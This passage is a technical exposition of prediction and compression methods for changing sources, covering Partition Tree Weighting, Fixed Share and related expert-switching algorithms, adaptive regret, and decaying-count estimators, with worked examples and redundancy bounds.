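Partition Tree Weighting, by Veness and colleagues, works with any base model and has a guarantee that holds for every string of every length. It saves time by restricting where segments may begin and end.

The method starts with a block of 2^d symbols, where d is large enough for the block to hold the whole string. It either keeps the block whole or cuts it in half. If it cuts, it has the same choice for each half, and so on down to single symbols. The resulting segments form a binary partition. Four symbols can be segmented in eight ways, five of which are binary partitions. The method can't, for example, make the two middle symbols into one segment, because it would first have to cut between them. For 32 symbols, 458,330 of the roughly two billion possible segmentations are binary partitions.

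We can describe a partition by recording whether the method cuts each block it reaches that is longer than one symbol. If partition P requires Γ(P) of these yes-or-no decisions, its prior weight is 2^(−Γ(P)), as if a fair coin decided each one. The weights add up to 1. The undivided block always gets weight 1/2 because it requires only one decision, so the prior strongly favours long segments.

With ρ for the probability that the base model gives a segment when it starts afresh there, the method assigns the string x the probability

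PTW_d(x) = Σ over partitions P of 2^(−Γ(P)) × ∏ over segments s in P of ρ(s)

Computing this sum directly would be hopeless for long strings. However, the source either has no change in the block, or the two halves form two separate problems of the same kind, each half the size. The sum therefore reduces to a recursion:

PTW_d(x) = ½ ρ(x) + ½ PTW_(d−1)(first half of x) × PTW_(d−1)(second half of x)

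For a single symbol, PTW₀ is just the base model's probability.

Each new symbol affects only the blocks that contain it, one of each size from 1 to 2^d. For a million symbols there are 21 such blocks. The method keeps a copy of the base model for each, started at the beginning of the block, and updates the averages from the smallest block to the largest. Once a block is complete, the method can discard its copy of the base model and keep only the block's probability until the neighbouring half is complete. In total, the method makes on the order of n log n base-model updates, or about 21 million for a million symbols, and uses memory of order log n. Storing the whole tree of blocks would take memory of order n log n. A copy of the KT estimator consists of two counts, so 21 copies need very little memory, but 21 copies of a very large base model may need too much.

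### The string 0011

The string 0011 shows how the weights work when the KT estimator is the base model. The estimator alone gives the string probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/6 × 3/8 = 3/128, which corresponds to a code length of 5.4 bits. The table lists the five binary partitions, with a bar at each cut.

| Partition | Prior weight | KT probability | Weight × probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
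| 0011 | 1/2 | 3/128 | 6/512 | 19% |
| 00 \| 11 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 | 29% |
| 0 \| 0 \| 11 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 6/512 | 19% |
| 00 \| 1 \| 1 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 6/512 | 19% |
| 0 \| 0 \| 1 \| 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 4/512 | 13% |

The total is 31/512, or about 0.0605, which gives a code length of 4.0 bits. The recursion reaches the same total in two steps. It first gives ½ × 3/8 + ½ × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/16 for 00 and, by symmetry, for 11. For the whole string, it then gives ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 5/16 × 5/16 = 31/512.

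The last column shows each partition's weight after the data are taken into account. The partition with a cut in the middle began with a weight of 1/8 and now has the largest, while the undivided string has dropped from 1/2 to 19%. Four symbols are too few to establish which partition is correct, but the method doesn't need to choose one because it averages over all of them.

Partition Tree Weighting saves bits only after the change. Both methods give the first 0 a probability of 1/2. Partition Tree Weighting gives the second 0 a probability of 11/16, slightly below the KT estimator's 3/4, because it allows for a change that hasn't happened. It then gives the first 1 a probability of 7/22 instead of 1/6, and the second 1 a probability of 31/56 instead of 3/8. For the string 0000, where nothing changes, it needs 2.4 bits, compared with 1.9 for the KT estimator. When the length is known in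 advance, the method never needs more than one bit more than the base model alone, because it gives the undivided string a weight of 1/2.

### The redundancy bound

The guarantee of Partition Tree Weighting follows from the same argument about weights. For every binary partition P, the method's code length is at most Γ(P) bits more than the base model would need if it were restarted at the cuts of P. Real change points usually don't fall where the method can cut with a single split, so it may have to break a true segment into several pieces.

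Suppose a coin changes after the 1,000th of 2,000 flips. The smallest suitable block has 2,048 positions. To cut after position 1,000, the method has to use pieces of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 flips before the change, and pieces of 8, 16 and 976 after it. Describing these nine pieces takes 17 questions, and therefore 17 bits. The KT estimator has to learn the bias again in each piece, which adds at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits for a piece of n flips. These bounds add up to 36.5 bits, so the total redundancy is at most 54 bits for any two biases. Merhav's formula gives 22 bits, while the pooled KT estimator lost more than a thousand on the two coins.

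If the change comes after flip 1,024 instead, one cut is enough. The description takes three bits and learning takes at most 12, for a total of at most 15. This is less than Merhav's 22 bits, which is consistent with his theorem because a change at the exact centre of the method's block is one of the exceptions it allows. In a block of this size, describing a single change takes between 3 and 21 bits, depending on its position. There is no reason to expect a real source to change more often at positions that are round numbers in binary, so these differences are a side effect of the fast recursion.

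For the general bound, Veness and colleagues prove that some binary partition includes all the true change points and has at most m = S(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) pieces, where S is the number of true segments and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Describing it takes at most 2m questions. Adding the cost of learning m biases in pieces of equal length, which is the worst case, gives a redundancy of at most

m (3 + ½ log₂ ⌈n/m⌉) bits

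This is of order S(log n)², compared with S log n for the lower bound. For the single change in 2,000 flips it gives 149 bits, almost three times the 54 bits for the actual pieces, because it allows for the worst positions. For a million binary symbols, the two formulas give the following totals:

| Segments | Merhav's leading terms (bits) | Guarantee for Partition Tree Weighting (bits) |
|---|---|---|
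| 2 | 40 | 431 |
| 10 | 279 | 1,913 |
| 100 | 2,970 | 15,643 |

With ten segments, the gap is guaranteed to be less than 240 bytes for the whole string, which hardly matters for a source that changes rarely. With a hundred segments, it is still under 0.016 bits per symbol. The gap becomes serious only when segments are short, where the choice of method affects the compressed size more.

The second factor of log n comes from learning the same bias repeatedly. Veness and colleagues show this indirectly with a base model that averages over a finite list of fixed predictors and so has almost nothing to learn. If the smallest weight on the list is 2^(−κ), the redundancy compared with the best sequence of switches between them is at most (2 + κ)m bits, which grows only in proportion to S log n. Each cut adds more redundancy when the base model has many parameters. A KT predictor with ten symbols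 of memory has 1,024 biases and must learn them all again in every piece. It also gains nothing if an old source returns, since each piece starts with empty counts.

The bound assumes that the block is the right size from the start. If the string's length is unknown, the method can double the block each time the string outgrows it. Veness and colleagues prove that this adds at most 0.58 bits per doubling, or about 12 bits for a million symbols.

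### Data that include the predictor's own actions

In all these results, the predictions have no effect on the symbols that follow. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a stream in which actions alternate with results. The test case is a bandit problem in which each option pays out with a fixed probability until an abrupt change. The extended method treats the whole history as data to compress and uses the code's probabilities to choose actions. Redundancy is measured against a player who knows the true payout probabilities, and it has two parts: the extra bits for predicting the payouts and the extra bits for predicting what that player would do.

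A naive version would predict the next action like any other symbol, sample from that prediction, and then learn from the result as if it were ordinary data. Suppose option A pays 80% of the time and B 20%, or the other way round, and an informed player always picks the better one. The program starts with even odds and happens to pick A. If it treats this pick as an informed player's choice, it becomes certain that A is better before it has seen any payouts. Later failures can't change its belief, because an informed player would never have picked A if B were better. Veness and colleagues call this the self-delusion problem.

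The solution is to treat the program's actions as given and update beliefs only from the payouts. In the same example, one failure of A then lowers the probability that A is better from 50% to 20%. To choose an action, the program randomly draws an environment according to its current beliefs and does what the informed player would do there. When the options are stationary, this is Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method from 1933.

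The new algorithm, ActivePTW, adds a step to Thompson sampling. It first draws one of the nested blocks that contain the present moment, according to how well each explains the payouts. It then uses only the counts from that block to draw a plausible payout probability for each option, and picks the option with the highest one. If there is evidence of a recent change, it will usually draw a short block and ignore older payouts. ActivePTW also uses a different prior. With K options, the answer to each question about a cut is "no" with prior probability K/(K + 1) instead of 1/2, because the program has to learn K payout probabilities again after every cut.

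The bound on the payout predictions carries over almost unchanged. With m defined as before and t rounds, the redundancy is at most

m (K + 2 + ½ K log₂ ⌈t/(Km)⌉) bits

For K = 1, this is the earlier bound. It holds for any sequence of actions, even if the program always picks the first option. Such a program could predict its own payouts very well and never find out that another option had become better. Veness and colleagues therefore stress that the bound is meaningful only for prediction and does not imply that the program identifies the true environment.

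In one example with ten options, option 1 at first gives a reward 20% of the time and the others 10%. After the change, option 2 gives a reward 80% of the time and all the others 20%. Option 1's rate stays the same, so a program that keeps choosing it gets no evidence of the change. A passive predictor can't miss evidence in this way, because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. One version of ActivePTW addresses the problem by sometimes picking an option at random, with probability about 1/√l when the drawn block has length l (3% for a block of 1,024 rounds). In this example it did better than the version without forced exploration, which performed about as badly as ordinary Thompson sampling.

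The random picks are wasted when nothing changes. Veness and colleagues cite a theorem from a textbook by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári showing that some conflict between doing well on stationary problems and adapting to change is unavoidable. If an algorithm's regret, measured here in lost payouts, grows only logarithmically on stationary bandit problems, then its regret on some changing problem is at least of order t/log t, which is almost a constant loss per round. Veness and colleagues expect the version with forced exploration to have low regret in many cases, but they leave the proof to future work.

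## Switching between predictors

The methods in the last section restart one base model after each change, which discards everything the model had learned. If several predictors are available, such as one code for English and another for French, a coder can instead run them side by side and change which one it relies on. Researchers in online learning call these predictors experts. An expert can be a fixed coin bias, a KT estimator or a large compressor, because the combining method uses only the probabilities each expert assigns.

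### Why a Bayesian mixture recovers slowly

The simplest way to combine K experts is a Bayesian mixture, which averages their probabilities just as the last section's methods average over segmentations. Each expert starts with a weight of 1/K. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The code length is therefore at most log₂ K bits more than the best expert's, or 3.3 bits for ten experts. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that the mixture never does better than the best single expert, although switching experts at the right times might save far more bits.

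The two coins used earlier produce 1,000 flips that come up 1 with probability 0.1, followed by 1,000 with probability 0.9. One expert always assigns probability 0.1 to a 1, and the other always assigns 0.9. Each 0 multiplies the ratio of the first expert's weight to the second's by nine, and each 1 divides it by nine. After 900 zeros and 100 ones, the second expert's weight is about 2^(−2536). It then recovers only as fast as it fell, so the weights become equal at flip 2,000, when the data end. The mixture needs as many bits in total as the code frozen at 0.1.

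The weights reflect each expert's total performance since the start, but after a change the coder should favor the expert that is predicting well now. If the first coin had been in use for 100,000 flips, recovery would take another 100,000.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced an algorithm called Fixed Share that keeps every weight large enough to recover quickly. It performs two steps after each symbol:

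1. It updates the weights as the Bayesian mixture does. Call the result for expert i vᵢ.
2. It takes a fraction α of each expert's weight, the share rate, and divides it equally among the other experts.

The new weight of expert i is therefore

wᵢ = (1 − α) vᵢ + α (1 − vᵢ) / (K − 1)

Suppose the two coin experts have equal weights, α is 0.01 and the next symbol is a 1. The first step changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, and the second changes them to 0.108 and 0.892.

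For any reasonable share rate, no weight can fall below α/(K − 1). With α = 1/2000, the second coin expert is about 11 bits behind when the coin changes, instead of 2,536. It makes up about 2.5 bits per flip on average, so it takes the lead after about five flips. Fixed Share stores one weight per expert and updates each weight in constant time per symbol, however long the sequence is.

Fixed Share performs exact Bayesian inference in a hidden Markov model, where an unseen mechanism picks the first expert at random. Before each later symbol, the mechanism keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves to one of the others, all equally likely. The algorithm's first step updates each expert's probability using the latest symbol, and the second accounts for a possible move before the next one. Koolen and de Rooij identify these steps as the forward algorithm, the standard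 way to compute such probabilities. It averages over all Kⁿ possible sequences of experts while storing only K weights.

The swapped-coin source in the first section follows this model exactly, with α = 1/100, so Fixed Share with that rate and the two true biases is the best possible predictor for it. But the guarantees hold for every individual sequence, regardless of what produced it.

### The cost of a switch

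Compare Fixed Share with a reference that follows one particular sequence of experts over n symbols and switches S times. The hidden Markov model gives this sequence of experts the prior probability

(1/K) × (α/(K − 1))^S × (1 − α)^(n − 1 − S)

Fixed Share's average includes this sequence, so the redundancy is at most minus the logarithm of its prior probability:

log₂ K + S log₂(K − 1) + S log₂(1/α) + (n − 1 − S) log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits

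The first two terms account for the choice of experts, the third for the switches, and the last for the symbols where no switch occurs. The bound is lowest when α equals the actual frequency of switches, S/(n − 1).

With 10 experts, 10,000 symbols and 5 switches, the best rate is about 0.0005. The four terms are then 3.3, 15.8, 54.8 and 7.2 bits, which add up to about 81 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per symbol. An encoder with access to the whole file in advance would need about 79 bits to specify the experts and the times of the switches, so Fixed Share uses only about 2 more bits by working symbol by symbol.

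Each switch adds about 16 bits to this bound. Switching to an expert that is better by 0.1 bits per symbol offsets this after 160 symbols, but an advantage of 0.01 bits takes 1,600, so it is not worth switching for a small improvement that lasts only briefly.

Regret this low depends on how predictions combine under log loss. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives Fixed Share a regret of order S log(Kn) for log loss and other "mixable" losses, for which a single combined prediction can do nearly as well as the mixture of experts. For losses that are merely bounded, the regret is of order √(nS log(Kn)), which grows much faster with the length of the data.

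### Choosing the share rate

In practice, nobody knows the number of switches in advance. The table gives the bound for the same example at other share rates.

| Share rate | Bound for five switches (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 119 |
| 0.0001 | 87 |
| 0.0005 | 81 |
| 0.001 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 197 |
| 0.1 | 1,555 |

A share rate 500 times too low adds only 38 bits, because it lengthens the code only at the five switches. But a rate 200 times too high adds almost 1,500 bits, because the algorithm moves weight away from the right expert after every symbol. Koolen and de Rooij restate a general result by Claire Monteleoni and Tommi Jaakkola. If β is the share rate that would have worked best on the data, using α instead adds at most (n − 1) D(β‖α) bits, where D is the divergence between coins with these two biases. The bound is the second section's formula for the loss of a frozen code, applied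 to the sequence of decisions to switch or stay.

An algorithm can lower the switching rate over time, to roughly 1/t at symbol t, so that no rate has to be chosen in advance. Koolen and de Rooij's bound for this version is about 101 bits in the example. If the rate decreases faster, the bound depends on the time of the last switch, so the bound stops growing if one expert remains best from then on.

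Alternatively, the algorithm can learn the rate. The switching method of Paul Volf and Frans Willems treats "switch" and "stay" as the two symbols of a binary sequence and predicts them with the KT rule. Learning the rate adds at most 1 + ½ log₂ n bits, or 7.6 bits for 10,000 symbols, which brings the bound to about 90 bits. But the method must keep a separate set of weights for every possible number of past switches, so its running time grows with the square of the length. Monteleoni and Jaakkola reduced the work by running about √n copies of Fixed Share with different rates and combining them, but their method requires n in advance.

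A newer framework, *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), lets both the share rate and the destination of the shared weight change at every step. In one version, a transformer controls both. The framework recovers the classical bound when the rate is constant and every expert receives an equal share. In portfolio management, a high share rate has a further disadvantage because changing the weights can cost money. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) proves a bound for Fixed Share with a separate term for this cost, proportional to α.

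Equal sharing suits abrupt changes, after which any expert may be the best. If the source drifts, the next good expert is probably similar to the current one. Koolen and de Rooij also arrange experts in a line, for example coin biases in small steps, and pass most of the shared weight to close neighbours. If the reference moves d steps in total over n symbols, one version needs at most (d + 2) log₂(n + 1) extra bits. For 20 steps in 10,000 symbols, the limit is 292 bits, whether the reference moves one step at a time or several at once.

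### When an earlier expert becomes best again

Fixed Share treats an expert that predicted well last month like one that has never predicted well. With 20,000 experts, identifying one takes about 14 bits at every switch, even if the best expert is always one of the same few. Yoav Freund asked whether an algorithm could avoid using that many bits each time it returns to an earlier expert. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) gives an efficient way to do this.

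Their method changes only how the shared weight is divided. Each expert receives a share proportional to its average past weight instead of an equal share. Suppose one of 20,000 experts had nearly all the weight for 200 of the first 1,000 symbols. Its average past weight is about 0.2, so it receives about 0.2α from each sharing step, compared with α/20,000 under equal sharing. That is 4,000 times as much, which gives the expert a head start of about 12 bits when it becomes useful again.

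The algorithm can use the plain average of all past weights, which requires storing only two numbers per expert. A version that emphasises recent weights has a better guarantee: apart from a small term, its extra loss is at most about twice the number of bits needed to describe the best sequence of experts from a small pool. The bound counts the bits for the switch times twice, but counts the bits for identifying each pool member among all the experts only once. For 30 segments that use 10 of 20,000 experts, identifying each segment's expert separately takes about 429 bits, while identifying the pool first and then choosing within it takes about 216.

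Bousquet and Warmuth tested the new method on artificial data, using squared error instead of log loss. In one test, 20,000 experts predicted random zeros and ones, and three accurate experts took turns in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, with each turn lasting 200 rounds. The Bayesian mixture never moved away from the first expert. Fixed Share recovered from each change with about the same loss, while the new method recovered faster whenever an earlier expert returned. In a test with ten accurate experts, the new method did slightly worse during the first cycle, when every expert was new, and better in the next two.

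When one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and another for 50, Fixed Share did worse than the plain Bayesian mixture because the second expert's weight never recovered within 50 rounds. The new method had the same problem at first, but the second expert's weight rose with each appearance, and after five 50-round segments it could recover in time. In these tests, the share rate was set using the true number of switches, which a user would not know.

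*Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) describes ordinary sharing as a "weak restart" because it adds a little of the initial weights back in each round. Koolen and de Rooij credit the paper with a Bayesian interpretation of Bousquet and Warmuth's method and a slightly better bound.

Returning to an earlier expert with little added regret is harder when the experts form a continuous set, such as all settings of a model with d parameters. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) study this problem in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* for exp-concave losses, which have the property that makes weighted averages work well under log loss. One approach covers the space with a fine grid and runs Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm on the grid points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is md + S for S switches among m settings, because it learns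 each setting only once. But the number of grid points can be exponential in d. The known efficient algorithms relearn the parameters after every switch and have regret of order dS.

Assos and colleagues prove that some of this gap is unavoidable for any polynomial-time algorithm if a conjecture about detecting hidden patterns in random networks is true. Such an algorithm can't guarantee regret much below S√d, even when the reference alternates between only two settings. With 100 parameters and 50 switches between two settings, the three formulas give about 250 for the grid, 500 for the computational limit and 5,000 for the known efficient algorithms. No one has determined where between the last two figures the best efficient algorithm's regret lies. The problem disappears for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, because relearning a setting adds little regret in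 any dimension.

### Guarantees on every interval

A learner can have low total regret and still predict badly for a long time. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) gives an example with squared error, in which the target is 1 for the first half of the rounds and −1 for the second. A learner that always predicts the average of past targets predicts 1 throughout the first half and then moves slowly towards 0. Over 2,000 rounds its total loss is about 2,000. The best fixed prediction, 0, has nearly the same loss, so the learner's regret over the whole sequence is tiny. But almost all of its loss comes in the second half, where a constant prediction of −1 would have no loss.

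Hazan and Seshadhri define adaptive regret as an algorithm's largest regret on any unbroken interval, compared with the best fixed decision for that interval. An algorithm with low adaptive regret also does well against a reference that changes over time, because its total regret is the sum of its regrets on the segments where the reference stays fixed. The reverse does not always hold, because an unusually good result on one segment can offset a bad one on another.

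For a finite set of experts, the minimum weight in Fixed Share already provides such a guarantee. With ten experts and a share rate of 0.0005, an expert's weight at the start of an interval adds at most 14.1 bits to the code length, and sharing adds at most 0.7 bits over the next 1,000 symbols. Fixed Share therefore uses at most 15 bits more than the best expert on every interval of that length. Koolen and de Rooij report that no algorithm can guarantee lower regret than Fixed Share and its versions with changing share rates on all intervals. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) develop this result in detail.

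Hazan and Seshadhri's own algorithm, Follow-the-Leading-History, extends this idea to learners that must estimate parameters. It starts a new copy of a base learner in every round, treats the copies as experts, and gives the new copy a weight of about 1/t in round t, so there is always a copy that started close to the latest change. To save time, the algorithm removes most copies after a few rounds. If a copy's starting round is an odd number times 2^k, the algorithm keeps that copy for 2^(k+2) + 1 further rounds. For example, a copy that starts in round 97 lasts five more rounds, while one that starts in round 96, which is 3 × 32, lasts 129. Over T rounds, about log T copies are active at any time.

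For exp-concave losses, the adaptive regret is of order log² T. Keeping all the copies would reduce it to log T, but the running time per round would grow with T. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) presents a general conversion that brings standard learners close to the best possible performance on every interval. Assos and colleagues note that these later guarantees depend on the interval's length, so they are more informative for short intervals.

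### Switching on a stationary source

The best expert can also change because the experts learn at different speeds, even if the source stays the same. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call the resulting delay the catch-up phenomenon. They compared two models on Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one that predicts each character from the character before it and one that uses the previous two. The book uses 84 symbols, so the first model has about 7,000 parameters to learn and the second about 586,000.

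The smaller model learned faster and was about 7,200 bits ahead after 26,000 characters. From then on the larger model predicted better, but it did not make up the deficit until about character 58,000. A Bayesian mixture of the two followed the smaller model until that point. Switching at character 26,000 would therefore have saved about 7,200 bits, minus the bits needed to encode the switch. The 2008 version of *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* reports a larger effect on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where the lead was 40,000 bits after 100,000 characters and lasted until about character 310,000.

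A novel's statistics may vary from chapter to chapter, so these texts alone don't prove that the effect occurs on stationary sources. But van Erven and colleagues also derive it for independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean near zero. One model assumes that the mean is zero, and the other estimates it. If the true mean is 0.1, the second model predicts better after about 100 draws, yet the mixture tends to give the first more weight until about draw 650, ignoring constant terms. The first model's lead is only about three bits, less than a switch usually adds to the code length, so switching helps substantially only when the larger model has many more parameters to learn.

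Van Erven and colleagues' remedy is the switch distribution, which averages over sequences of models and is closely related to Fixed Share. On *Alice*, it followed the larger model almost as soon as that model began to predict better. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the switch distribution both eventually selects the true model, if that model is on the list, and has a total prediction error that grows at the best possible rate in many problems where Bayesian averaging can be worse by a factor of log n.

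Improving one predictor can sometimes help more than switching between predictors. In *Discussion on the paper*, a reply to van Erven and colleagues, Murray explains that the larger model does badly at first because it learns each two-character context separately. Murray confirmed that the same delay appears on text generated by a model of exactly this kind, which is a stationary source. A smoothed version that also uses statistics from shorter contexts removed the delay and beat both original models almost from the start. Over the first half of *Alice*, it needed about 50,000 fewer bits than the switch distribution, or roughly 0.6 fewer bits per character. That saving is about seven times the 7,200 bits that depended on the timing of the switch.

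### When no expert fits

All these guarantees compare the algorithm with the experts it was given. Suppose the two coin experts, with biases of 0.1 and 0.9, are used to predict a new coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.99. A weighted average of their predictions can never exceed 0.9, so Fixed Share needs at least 0.18 bits per flip on average, while a code for the new coin would need only 0.08. This difference remains however long the coin is in use, whatever the share rate.

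Adding an expert that keeps learning, such as a KT estimator restarted from time to time, would solve the problem for this coin. Follow-the-Leading-History does the same for more complex learners, and Partition Tree Weighting also uses fresh copies of its base model. But a fresh copy can only learn patterns that its model can represent. If the new source alternated strictly between 0 and 1, the sequence would be perfectly predictable, but a KT estimator that ignores the order of symbols would still need about one bit per symbol, however often it was restarted.

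## Forgetting old data by decaying counts

Partition Tree Weighting and Fixed Share run several predictors on the same data. This is rarely practical for a compressor that already keeps a separate predictor for every context. A typical statistical compressor has millions of these small predictors (Mattern, 2013, *On Probability Estimation via Relative Frequencies and Discount*), so each should occupy only a few bytes and need only a few operations per symbol. Most practical coders therefore keep one estimate per context and give old symbols less weight. According to Mattern (2011, *Combining non-stationary prediction, optimization and mixing for data compression*), programmers discovered more or less by accident that this improves compression, when limited numerical precision forced them to scale down their counts from time to time.

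### Windows, halving and decay

A sliding window is the most direct method. The predictor applies the KT rule to only the last k symbols. It has to store them so that it can subtract the oldest from its counts when a new one arrives. On a coin with a fixed bias, the expected redundancy is of order 1/k bits per symbol, but O'Neill, Hutter and colleagues (2012) point out in *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* that no good bound holds for every string. Suppose runs of k zeros alternate with runs of k ones. At the start of each run the window contains only the opposite symbol, and for large k the KT rule uses about 1.44 bits per symbol over the run. Storing the string uncompressed would take only 1 bit per symbol, even though the string is almost perfectly predictable.

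Periodic halving needs no stored symbols. The coder halves all its counts whenever their total reaches a limit, such as 255. In the general version that Mattern analyses, the coder can multiply the counts by any factor below 1, but no count may fall below 1, so every symbol keeps a positive probability. If the coin's probability of giving a 1 changes from 0.1 to 0.9 and the limit is 255, the counts favour a 1 after about 128 flips, wherever in the cycle the change comes. A change later in the cycle leaves more old counts to outweigh, but the next halving comes sooner and removes half of them.

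With exponential decay, the coder multiplies both counts by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new symbol. With a factor of 31/32, the total count settles at 32, and a symbol loses half its weight after 22 more symbols.

A still simpler rule stores only the estimated probability p of a 1. When a symbol x arrives (0 or 1), the rule moves p a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

p ← p + (x − p)/N

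With N = 32, observing a 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.516. If N is a power of two, a computer can do the division by shifting bits. Mattern (2015) shows in *On Probability Estimation by Exponential Smoothing* that decaying counts follow the same rule, except that the steps start larger and shrink to 1/N as the total of the counts approaches N.

The rule predicts poorly when a long run ends. During a run of zeros, it lowers the probability of a 1 exponentially, while the KT estimator lowers it roughly in inverse proportion to the run's length. After 1,000 zeros, encoding a 1 takes 11 bits with the KT estimator and 47 bits with this rule at N = 32. Mattern's 2011 version therefore keeps the estimate between ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, no symbol takes more than ten bits. This limit works much like the minimum weight that Fixed Share gives to every expert.

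### What a fixed rate costs

On a stationary coin, the loss from a fixed rate follows from how much the estimate fluctuates. The estimate is a weighted average of past symbols. The latest has weight 1/N, the one before it (1/N)(1 − 1/N), and so on. The variance of the estimate is therefore p(1 − p), the variance of one flip, times the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/(2N − 1). An estimate that is wrong by a small amount δ loses about δ²/(2p(1 − p) ln 2) bits per symbol. Replacing δ² by the variance gives an average loss of

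1 / (2(2N − 1) ln 2) bits per symbol

The bias p cancels out, although the approximation is poor when p is very close to 0 or 1. With N = 32, the loss is about 0.0115 bits per symbol, or about 11,000 bits over a million flips, while the KT estimator loses about 10 bits in total. Decaying counts keep losing bits because the estimate is only as accurate as an average of the last 63 symbols, however many flips there have been.

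The formula agrees well with a test in Matt Mahoney's online book *Data Compression Explained*. The test compressed a million digits of π with N near 32, and the resulting file was about 5,180 bytes above the theoretical minimum. The formula gives 5,070 bytes.

After a jump from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected estimate k flips later is 0.9 − 0.8(1 − 1/N)^k. With N = 32, this estimate passes 1/2 after about 22 flips, whether the old coin was in use for a thousand flips or a million. The table shows how the losses change with N. Its figures for the jump are calculated from the expected estimate and leave out random fluctuations.

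| N | Loss over a million flips of a stationary coin (bits) | Flips after the jump until a 1 is favoured | Loss from one jump (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11,450 | 22 | 37 |
| 128 | 2,830 | 88 | 144 |
| 512 | 705 | 355 | 574 |
| 2,048 | 176 | 1,419 | 2,294 |

Making N four times as large divides the permanent loss by four and multiplies the loss from each jump by four. If the coin's probability jumps between 0.1 and 0.9 every L flips, the loss per segment of L flips is about L/(4N ln 2) + 1.12N bits. This is lowest when N is about 0.57√L. For segments of 1,000 flips, the best N is about 18 and the loss is about 40 bits per segment. For segments of a million flips, the best N is about 570 and the loss is about 1,270 bits per segment.

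No fixed rate suits both frequent and rare changes. With N = 570, a coin whose bias jumps every 1,000 flips would take more than 400 extra bits per segment instead of 40. With N = 18, a million flips without a change would take about 20,000 extra bits. Even the best fixed rate is inefficient when segments are long, because its loss per change grows like √L. Merhav's lower bound is about 30 bits per change in a string of a million symbols.

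### Guarantees for every string

The same square root appears in Mattern's 2015 analysis, which assumes nothing about how the string arose. The reference divides a binary string of length n into s segments and uses the best-fitting bias in each. If the estimate starts at 1/2 and the user chooses the best fixed rate for that n, the redundancy is at most

s (3.701 √n + 1) bits

The best N for a million symbols is about 780. The bound is then about 3,700 bits for one segment and 37,000 bits for ten. Under Partition Tree Weighting, the bound for ten segments is 1,913 bits.

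Mattern also identifies the worst strings for a single segment. They are either all zeros or all zeros except for a single 1 at the end (or the same with the symbols exchanged). For a million symbols with N = 780, encoding that last 1 takes about 1,850 bits, compared with 21 for the KT estimator. Much of the worst-case loss therefore comes from letting the estimated probability of a symbol get arbitrarily close to zero.

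Mattern's 2013 paper proves a redundancy bound of order s√n log n for periodic scaling of counts. A KT estimator that discards all its counts at growing intervals has a slightly better bound, of order s√(n log n). But Mattern reports that in practice a full reset typically compresses worse than scaling, which keeps some of the old statistics. The order of these bounds is a poor guide for choosing a method, because the bounds must cover strings that real files seldom resemble.

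### Drift and the length of the window

Bounds that count segments are of little use when the source changes gradually. Suppose a coin's bias rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a million flips, in 800 steps of 0.001. The sequence has 801 segments, so the 2015 bound is about three million bits, three times the size of the uncompressed string.

Mattern (2017), in *Generalized Probability Smoothing*, replaces the number of segments with a measure of how far the probabilities move:

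C = 1 + the sum, over all changes, of the absolute differences in the symbols' probabilities

Each step of 0.001 changes the probabilities of both symbols, so it adds 0.002 to C. The whole drift gives C = 2.6, the same as a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9. With a suitable rate and a small minimum probability for each symbol, the redundancy is of order C√(n log n). For this drift the bound is roughly 28,500 bits, or less than 0.03 bits per symbol. The bound also applies to alphabets with more than two symbols.

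One term in the bound grows with the window length N and the amount of movement C. Another grows with the number of symbols n and shrinks as N rises. Balancing the two makes the best N proportional to √(n/C), apart from logarithmic factors. If C is a hundred times larger and n stays the same, the best window is about a tenth as long.

If the drift is known to be steady, a longer window is better. Suppose the bias moves by r per flip. The estimate lags about N flips behind, so it is wrong by about rN, and the resulting loss grows with the square of N. The loss from random fluctuations shrinks as 1/N. The sum of the two is lowest when

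N³ = p(1 − p) / (4r²)

For a coin near 1/2 whose bias moves at 0.8 per million flips, this gives an N of about 4,600. Drift a thousand times as fast shortens the best window by a factor of a hundred, to 46, and raises the loss per symbol from about 0.0001 to 0.012 bits. Choosing N by Mattern's bound would give only about 230 for the slow drift, because the bound must also cover a sudden jump of the same total size.

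If the bias instead wanders at random, with steps of standard deviation σ, a similar calculation gives a best N of √(p(1 − p))/σ. When p is near 1/2 and σ is 0.001, the best N is about 500. To choose N, a user therefore has to know both the kind of change and its speed, and both are usually unknown for a new file.

### Rates that slow down

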